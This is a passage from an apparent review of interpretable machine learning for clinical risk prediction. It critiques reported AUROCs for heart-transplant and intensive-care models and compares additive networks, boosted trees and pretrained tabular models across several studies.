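The Chinese results cannot be ordinary AUROCs. Fourteen patients can form only 13, 24, 33, 40, 45, 48 or 49 pairs of one who died and one who survived, depending on how many died. Even with tied pairs counted as half, the closest possible values to 0.821 are 37/45 (0.822) and 39.5/48 (0.823). The 0.804 in the results table is also impossible. An average over resampled patients could give either number, but the team mentions no resampling. The reported accuracy of 80% is impossible too, since 11 correct predictions out of 14 is 79% and 12 is 86%.

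The text gives an AUROC interval of 0.762 to 0.880, a margin of ±0.059. For 14 patients, the formula gives a margin of at least ±0.22, regardless of how many died. These patients therefore provide almost no evidence about how well GINN works in China.

### The same task in 2022

In *Enhanced survival prediction using explainable artificial intelligence in heart transplantation*, Lisboa, Jayabalan and colleagues (2022) had already used the same American registry to predict one-year deaths with a partial response network, which keeps the useful curves and pairs from a trained network. GINN's paper doesn't cite this study, although it compares GINN with the same four models.

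Lisboa and colleagues trained their network on 31,315 transplants from 1997 to 2013 and used later ones to choose its settings. The final test used 4,750 transplants from 2017 and 2018, whose outcomes the developers did not know.

| Model | Lisboa and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Partial response network | 0.628 | – |
| GINN | – | 0.827 |
| EBM | 0.634 | 0.774 |
| IHTSA | 0.635 | 0.773 |
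| IHTSA, recalibrated | 0.643 | 0.755 |
| IMPACT | 0.602 | 0.643 |

IHTSA was a finished model, so better design or training can't explain why it scored 0.138 higher in the GINN study. The test patients or the calculation must have differed, and that difference probably raised GINN's score as well.

Other studies agree with the lower figures. *Improving prediction of heart transplantation outcome using deep learning techniques* tested IHTSA and IMPACT on American transplants from 1997 to 2011. Their AUROCs were 0.654 and 0.608, according to a review by Sharma, Kamal and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in heart and lung transplantation*. Mohammadi, Farahani and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality prediction of heart transplantation using machine learning models*, pooled 12 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65, or 0.64 for externally validated models.

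Some models have scored much higher, but the testing method can change a score substantially. In their review, Sharma and colleagues describe a study of 59,590 American adults in which a random forest had an AUROC of 0.893 when the researchers shuffled patients from all years together, but only 0.657 when they trained on earlier years and tested on later ones. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless repeat GINN's results without questioning them.

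The 2022 network also had a more believable external test. On 2,293 Scandinavian transplants, its AUROC was 0.626 (95% confidence interval 0.588 to 0.665), and its predicted risks closely matched the observed rates. Unlike IHTSA and IMPACT, it was also well calibrated on the later American patients. One reason is that the network uses the year of transplant as a predictor, so it can extrapolate the long-term fall in death rates. With an AUROC this low, the model can't reliably identify which patients will die, but it may be useful for estimating a group's average risk.

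GINN's curves are easier to believe than its AUROCs because the 2022 network produced similar ones. Both networks had a U-shaped curve for the recipient's age, a nearly straight rise in risk with the donor's age, and a rise in risk after about three and a half hours of ischaemic time. This agreement suggests that the patterns are in the data, but both teams used the American registry, so it doesn't show that the curves hold elsewhere.

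### Predicting when a patient will die

GINN predicts death within one fixed period, so the team had to exclude 512 patients with less than a year of follow-up. A survival model can use such patients, because if someone leaves a study after six months, the researchers still know that the person lived at least that long. Statisticians call such a patient's time of death censored.

Cox regression describes the hazard, which is the rate of death at time t among patients still alive:

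hazard = λ₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

An additive network can replace each βx with a curve f(x). The 2024 review *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* lists CoxNAM as one such model. Each predictor still has only one curve, which applies at all times. If being on a ventilator doubles the hazard in the first week under this model, it also doubles the hazard a year later.

Van Ness, Block and Udell (2024), in *DNAMite*, remove this restriction. Their model predicts the risk of death by each of several dates, and each predictor's network gives a separate contribution for each date. Take an invented intensive-care patient with two abnormal blood results:

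| | Death within 7 days | Death within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| High anion gap (a sign of acid in the blood) | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Uneven red blood cells | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Total log-odds | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Risk | 8% | 35% |

A doctor can see that the anion gap matters more in the first week and the red blood cells matter more over the year. However, each date has a separate output, and the formula allows the predicted risk to fall from one date to a later one. The smooth monotonic output layer for cardiovascular risk prevents this.

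To allow for censoring, the training loss gives extra weight to patients whose outcomes are known. If 80% of patients are still under observation after a year, each known one-year survivor counts 1.25 times (1/0.8) to stand in for those who left. The simplest form of this weighting assumes that leaving is unrelated to the patient's predictors.

Unlike the original neural additive model, this model divides each predictor into ranges, learns a list of numbers for each range, and blends each list with those of neighbouring ranges. More blending makes the predictor's curve smoother. Missing values have their own range, which avoids problems like the false drop at 332 in the PF ratio curve.

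On artificial data, Van Ness and colleagues' network recovered the true curves more closely than earlier additive networks did. On real data, they report that it was about as accurate as other survival models and better calibrated. They argue that additive models need to be well calibrated from the start because correcting the risks afterwards makes the curves harder to interpret. However, adding a constant to the log-odds, which is the correction the UCLA model needs, leaves every curve unchanged.

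PseudoNAM and *ADHAM* (2025) are also additive survival networks. PseudoNAM took more than five hours to train on two of Van Ness and colleagues' five datasets. *SurvNAM* (Utkin, Satyukov and Konstantinov, 2021) uses an additive network to approximate a black-box survival model, so its curves are a post-hoc explanation of that model.

### The dnamite package on intensive-care records

In *dnamite*, Van Ness and Udell (2025) turned this design into a Python package and demonstrated it on 36,639 patients from MIMIC-III. They first predicted in-hospital death as a yes-or-no outcome. A model using a standard set of clinical measurements had an AUROC of 0.852 on a random fifth of the patients. The AUROC rose to 0.879 when the software chose 12 predictors and one pair from 757 candidates.

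Breathing rate was the most important predictor overall but only the fourth most important among patients who had a measurement. Patients in the separate range for missing values had a much lower predicted risk, probably because staff monitor the sickest patients most closely. A hospital that records everyone's breathing rate automatically would lose this signal.

The survival model used 17 predictors and four pairs of predictors. For death within seven days, the most important predictor was code status, the instruction on how much treatment to give in an emergency. Doctors and families often limit treatment because they expect the patient to die, so the model's predictions partly reflect their judgement. An analyst who wants a warning independent of that judgement would need to remove this predictor, which is easy because the package lists its importance. Variation in red blood cell size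 was relatively more important for death within a year.

Van Ness and Udell found the survival model reasonably well calibrated, but the data make this hard to judge. For patients with no recorded death, follow-up ends at their last discharge. Patients usually go home because they are recovering, so those who leave are healthier than those who stay. The weighting then uses the sicker patients who remain to represent those who left, which may make the predicted risks too high. The calibration plots may not show any such bias because they estimate the observed death rates from the same incomplete follow-up. The test patients also all came from the same hospital as the training patients.

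### Other tests on patients

Only two studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to have tested an additive neural network on patients from other institutions, although there may be others under different names. They are the GINN study and *Deep Learning-Based 30-Day Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Bone and Bone Marrow*, which covers patients whose cancer had spread to the bone or bone marrow. In the second study, the researchers trained several networks on one American intensive-care database and tested five of them on 199 patients from another, 47 of whom died. One of the five, GAM-NN, appears from its name to be an additive network. It ranked patients noticeably worse in the new database and was less well calibrated, so the researchers dropped it. Three of the other networks had the same problem, so the additive design was probably not the cause. The comparison is also imprecise because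 there were only 47 deaths.

The evidence is therefore one large study with unreliable figures and one small study in which the network did poorly. Neither study, nor the dnamite demonstration, used its network prospectively or measured whether it improved care.

Sharma and colleagues describe such evidence for InsighTx, a boosted-tree model that assesses donor lungs while a machine keeps them working outside the body. In a blinded study, using the model multiplied the odds that doctors would transplant a suitable pair of lungs by 13 (95% confidence interval 4 to 45) and reduced the odds for an unsuitable pair by 60%. No additive network appears to have had a comparable test.

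## How much accuracy the constraints cost

The single-hospital studies are too small to measure how much a constraint reduces accuracy. At UCLA, chance alone could have moved the additive network's AUROC by 0.03 in either direction, and the constraint may well reduce it by less than that. Comparisons across many datasets are more precise, but most of those datasets are not clinical.

Selbæk and Hammer tested interpretable models and explanations of black-box models in the same experiment. They used 13 real datasets. Eight had a yes-or-no outcome, and three of these were medical (diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer). They trained random forests, boosted trees, support vector machines and ordinary neural networks on each dataset, using 20 random splits into training and test cases.

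### Turning an explanation into a predictor

A reader should be able to rebuild a model's predictions from an explanation that correctly describes how the model uses its predictors. With partial dependence, the reader looks up each of a patient's values on the matching curve and adds the differences from each curve's average to the average predicted risk. For example, if the average predicted risk is 12%, the age curve at 75 is 4 percentage points above its average, the heart-failure curve is 3 points above and the blood-pressure curve is 1 point below, the rebuilt prediction is 12 + 4 + 3 − 1 = 18%.

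SHAP gives a list of contributions for each case instead of a curve. For each feature, such as age, Selbæk and Hammer therefore sorted the training cases into 20 groups by value, averaged the feature's contributions within each group, and joined the averages into a curve. For LIME, they first multiplied each slope by the difference between the case's value and the average. Then they added up the curves as before, fitting only the overall level.

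These are the average AUROCs on the eight yes-or-no datasets:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of the four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model with spline curves | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Replacing straight lines with curves improved performance by 0.017, and the black boxes improved it by another 0.017. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the second improvement to interactions. They prove that when the predictors are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the closest additive approximation to the black box, so anything it misses must be an interaction. Predictors in real data are rarely independent, and a different additive model might have done better, so interactions may explain only part of the gap.

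The additive model ranks 10.0% of pairs wrongly and the black boxes 8.3%, so the gap of 0.017 amounts to about a fifth more ranking mistakes for the additive model.

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a black box with explanations performs well. The user keeps the black box's AUROC of 0.917, and the SHAP curves predict the outcome almost as well as the additive model does. They consider this some evidence against Rudin's position but say it does not settle the debate, which also depends on matters such as whether people can contest a decision.

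But the comparison of 0.895 with 0.900 shows how well the curves predict the outcome, not how faithfully they describe the black box. Over all 13 datasets, the SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variance in the black boxes' predictions, and the partial dependence curves 70%. The rest includes the interactions that make the black box more accurate. A doctor using a black box explained by these curves would therefore get better predictions, but the curves would not fully account for them. An additive model's curves fully account for its predictions, though those may be slightly less accurate.

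The problem can be worse for neural networks. In artificial data where every pair of predictors had a correlation of 0.85, the partial dependence curves reproduced 91% of the variance in a random forest's predictions but only 54% of the variance in a neural network's. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that networks give extreme outputs for combinations of values that rarely occur, but did not test this. Many laboratory values in patient records are also strongly correlated.

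### Additive models against boosted trees

Zhao and Welsch (2026), in *FlagGAM*, compared several tree-based and rule-based models on six datasets, averaging over 1,000 random divisions of each. Their own model replaces the curves with thresholds, such as a bilirubin level of at least 5.94, and adds up the contributions of the thresholds that a case meets. They did not allow the explainable boosting machine (EBM) to use pairs, so its scores show what single-predictor curves can do. The AUROCs were:

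| Dataset | Logistic regression | FlagGAM | EBM, no pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.836 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.866 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| Heart disease | 0.865 | 0.880 | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| German credit | 0.758 | 0.775 | 0.792 | 0.815 |
| Census income | 0.903 | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.928 |
| Bank marketing | 0.784 | 0.801 | 0.807 | 0.821 |

The EBM's curves recovered between 60% and 86% of XGBoost's lead over logistic regression, leaving a gap of at most 0.013 on the medical datasets and 0.023 on the credit data. FlagGAM, which uses thresholds instead of curves, was slightly less accurate than the EBM, but its AUROC fell the least when Zhao and Welsch deleted values or added noise in three of the datasets. A less flexible model can therefore be the better choice for a hospital with incomplete records.

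Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven standard ones on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This requires only that additive models are not always worse, so it is compatible with a small average loss of accuracy like the one in the table, where XGBoost beat the EBM every time.

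The largest of these comparisons, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested nine interpretable methods for predicting quantities and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, using 216 datasets in total. It included no black box, so it cannot show how much interpretability reduces accuracy, but it does show how much the choice of interpretable model matters. For quantities, the EBM ranked first. The next group included IGANN, an additive network and the study's only neural method, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear models were near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had a slight lead, and most of the others, including logistic regression and IGANN, were hard to tell apart.

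The EBM's lead over IGANN does not prove that trees make better curves than networks. IGANN's developers had earlier found it more accurate than the EBM, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues think this was because the EBM in that study could not use pairs, so the pairs may explain much of the difference. Billa and colleagues also ran everything on one processor core with a time limit, and IGANN was the slowest method to train.

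The researchers then tried to use properties of the dataset, such as its size and how close it was to linear, to predict which method would perform best. This worked when the models were predicting quantities, but not when they were predicting yes-or-no outcomes. A hospital that wants to predict whether patients will die would therefore have to try several interpretable models on its own data.

The most direct evidence of how the additive constraint affects a neural network's accuracy is still a 2020 comparison on intensive-care data, in which the neural additive model scored 0.002 below an unrestricted network. MEDIC, a prototype network, performed about as well as the models it was compared with on three small medical datasets.

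### A network explained by rules

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, report almost no loss of accuracy with a network that is not additive in the original predictors. They first train an ordinary network, then use a sparse autoencoder (a second, small network) to convert the outputs of the first network's last hidden layer into features, most of which should be zero for any one case. The score for each class is a weighted sum of these features.

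The features have no meaning at first. To interpret a feature, the team takes the training cases that activate it most and searches for a short rule that fits only those cases. In census data on income, the rule for one feature was "not married, no bachelor's degree, and capital gains of at most 8,028".

The scores below are macro F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases for each class and averages over the classes:

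| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | Ordinary network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| German credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 |
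| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

XNNTab was within 0.008 of the ordinary network on every dataset. This is unsurprising because it still uses the ordinary network's hidden layers to compute its features. The rules describe those features only approximately. One rule, about unmarried people, covers 76% of the cases that activate its feature most, and another covers only 24%. Some features have no rule but still affect predictions. A prediction uses an average of 29 features for the census data and 115 for forest cover, too many for most readers to check.

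Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, although they acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and incomplete. Like MonoNet, the model has the weakness that its readable sum sits on top of an opaque network. The results therefore give little evidence of how much accuracy a model loses when a person can read it from end to end. The comparison also includes no additive model and no clinical data.

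### Stronger black boxes in 2026

All these studies measured the loss of accuracy against trees or against networks trained from scratch, which by late 2026 were no longer the most accurate black-box models for tabular data. According to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, an undated leaderboard page, the best single models on TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets, are all pretrained transformers of the same general kind as TabPFN. Boosted trees still give the most accuracy for the computation they use.

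*Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, October 2026) ranked 13 models on 19 datasets using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. LimiX-2, a pretrained model, came first with 1,503, and TabPFN-3.5 scored 1,363. LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, scored 673, logistic regression 554 and XGBoost 527. By the usual Elo formula, LimiX-2's 830-point lead over LightGBM means it would beat LightGBM about 99% of the time.

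An Elo rating depends on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model that always won by 0.001 would be rated just as highly. Logistic regression also ranked above XGBoost, which is odd because XGBoost beat it on all six of Zhao and Welsch's datasets. The order at the top agrees with the TabArena leaderboard, but the ratings don't measure how much AUROC a hospital would lose by choosing an additive model. That loss is probably larger against current black boxes than it was against those of a few years ago. Readable models can recover part of it, as Jia and colleagues showed by using TabPFN to choose interactions for an EBM.

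### Hip fractures, kidney injury and falls

The largest recent comparison on patient records comes from Sweden. *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* (Axelsson, Litsne and colleagues, 2026) followed 3.5 million people aged 50 or over, of whom 142,327 broke a hip. The study started with 139,980 candidate predictors from national registers, including diagnoses, prescriptions and marital status. Its main model was DeepSurv, which replaces the weighted sum in Cox regression with an unrestricted neural network.

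On 354,261 people held back for testing, DeepSurv with 2,500 predictors had an AUROC of 0.89 for fractures within a year, the same as XGBoost. With 35 predictors, its AUROC was 0.88. Cox regression reached 0.87. After the team corrected a tendency to overestimate risk, the predictions of the Cox and DeepSurv models closely matched the observed fracture rates.

The black boxes' lead of about 0.02 is small, but small differences can affect many people in a screening programme. The team set four Cox and DeepSurv models to find 80% of the fractures that would happen within five years. Between 6.7% and 7.9% of the people they flagged went on to have one. In a population of 100,000 with 2,300 fractures, finding 1,840 of them would mean flagging about 27,500 people at 6.7% and 23,300 at 7.9%, so the choice among these models could add about 4,200 people to the list for further examination.

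The choice of predictors mattered far more than the choice of model. Sweden recommends looking for people who have recently had a fracture, but recent fracture alone had an AUROC of 0.55 at two years. *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* reports a similar contrast for falls in hospital, where its black-box ensemble scored about 0.95 and a model limited to the predictors in guidelines scored about 0.82. Such a gap does not measure the accuracy lost by making a model interpretable, because the two models had different information.

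Smaller studies also found little difference between Cox regression and black boxes. *Prediction of subsequent fragility fractures* compared Cox regression, a random survival forest and DeepSurv in 7,578 patients with weak bones and found no significant difference between them. In the patients with milder bone loss, Cox regression was significantly better than the other two.

In *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave XGBoost and logistic regression the same eight variables to predict kidney injury after an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. XGBoost was only modestly better. Its AUROC fell from 0.876 at the hospital that supplied the training data to 0.819 at a second hospital. This drop of 0.057 is more than three times the average gap between additive models and black boxes in Selbæk and Hammer's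 experiment, so moving a model to another hospital can reduce accuracy more than making it interpretable does.

In *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models*, Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used a black-box model to improve an interpretable one. Their data covered 220,341 people in Scotland aged 50 or over, of whom 3.85% had a fall or a related injury within a year. They trained a random survival forest (many decision trees that predict when an event will happen) and applied SHAP to see how it used 59 predictors. They then recommended which predictors to drop from a Cox model, which to fit with a curve, and which pairs needed an interaction term.

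The revised model dropped 15 predictors, used curves for the effects of age, frailty, body mass index and local deprivation, and let the effect of age vary with frailty, stroke, osteoporosis and one type of diuretic. Its C-index rose from 0.715 to 0.719 (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.001 to 0.007). The gain was larger when there were 409 predictors to choose from, with the C-index rising from 0.713 to 0.722 and the number of coefficients falling from 423 to 129. Calibration also improved.

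The main benefit was a shorter model that predicted slightly better. As with the partial response network, the finished model no longer needs the black box. Errors in the SHAP explanation can therefore lead to a poor choice of terms, but they cannot make the final model's coefficients unfaithful. The gain of 0.004 measures the improvement from the added terms, not the difference in accuracy between the Cox model and the forest.

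### Why the gap is often small for patients

Doctors have already built many interactions into the predictors. Body mass index divides weight by the square of height, and the PF ratio divides the oxygen pressure in the blood by the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A model needs only a curve to represent obesity if it receives body mass index, but it needs a joint term if it receives weight and height separately. A diagnosis used as a predictor can combine dozens of findings.

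An additive model that sums effects on the log-odds scale can also represent a condition that raises risk more in patients who are already ill, because the same contribution adds more percentage points to a risk of 30% than to a risk of 5%.

Rare outcomes make any further interactions hard to learn. Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients die, and two unrelated conditions each affect 5% of the patients. Only about 25 patients have both. At the average risk, probably none of them would die, and even if the combination made death eight times as likely, only about two would. A black box trained on so few deaths may learn noise instead of the interaction. Records also omit many causes of an outcome, such as the loose rug or icy pavement behind a fall, and this limits the accuracy of every method in the same way.

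The accuracy gap should be large when interactions are strong, affect many cases, and can be learned from the examples available. This was true of location in the house-price data, and of time of day and type of day in the bicycle-hire data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise notes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among several predictors but remain competitive with neural networks on small tables. In medicine, a large gap is most likely with raw signals. A single point on a heart tracing means little on its own, so adding up a separate curve for each point would miss the shape that a cardiologist looks for.

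### Many nearly equal models

Rudin, Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr offer a more general explanation for small gaps, based on the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one. If this set is large and varied, with every model within, say, 0.01 of the best AUROC, it probably includes a readable one.

A large set of accurate models may not include an additive one. Suppose two tests are each abnormal in half of all patients, independently of each other, and a patient is ill when exactly one of them is abnormal. Countless networks with different weights can identify the ill patients perfectly, but all of them contain the interaction between the tests. Every additive model has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Its scores for the two ill groups must add up to the same total as its scores for the two healthy groups, so if one ill group ranks above both healthy groups, the other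 ranks below both.

The UCLA test set had 87 deaths, too few to reliably distinguish models whose AUROCs differ by 0.01, so a readable model can easily look as good as the best one. The Swedish team had hundreds of thousands of test patients and could measure an AUROC to within about 0.01, so a lead of 0.02 is probably real. As the data grow, a readable model will match the best one only if the true relation is close to additive. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

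If several very different kinds of model are about equally accurate, as they are for predicting pneumonia deaths and hip fractures, it is worth searching for a readable model that does as well. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand, more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets, though the remaining difference may still matter to patients.

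If many readable models are nearly equally accurate, the data cannot show which of them has the right curves. Chang and colleagues showed this with additive models of the MIMIC-II records. Two such models could also give the same patient different risks. A doctor who reads one set of curves should therefore check whether the other good models agree with it.

When models are nearly equal in accuracy, an analyst can choose among them for other reasons. Vallon and colleagues, for example, fixed the directions of predictors' effects in their prostate cancer model without lowering its AUROC.
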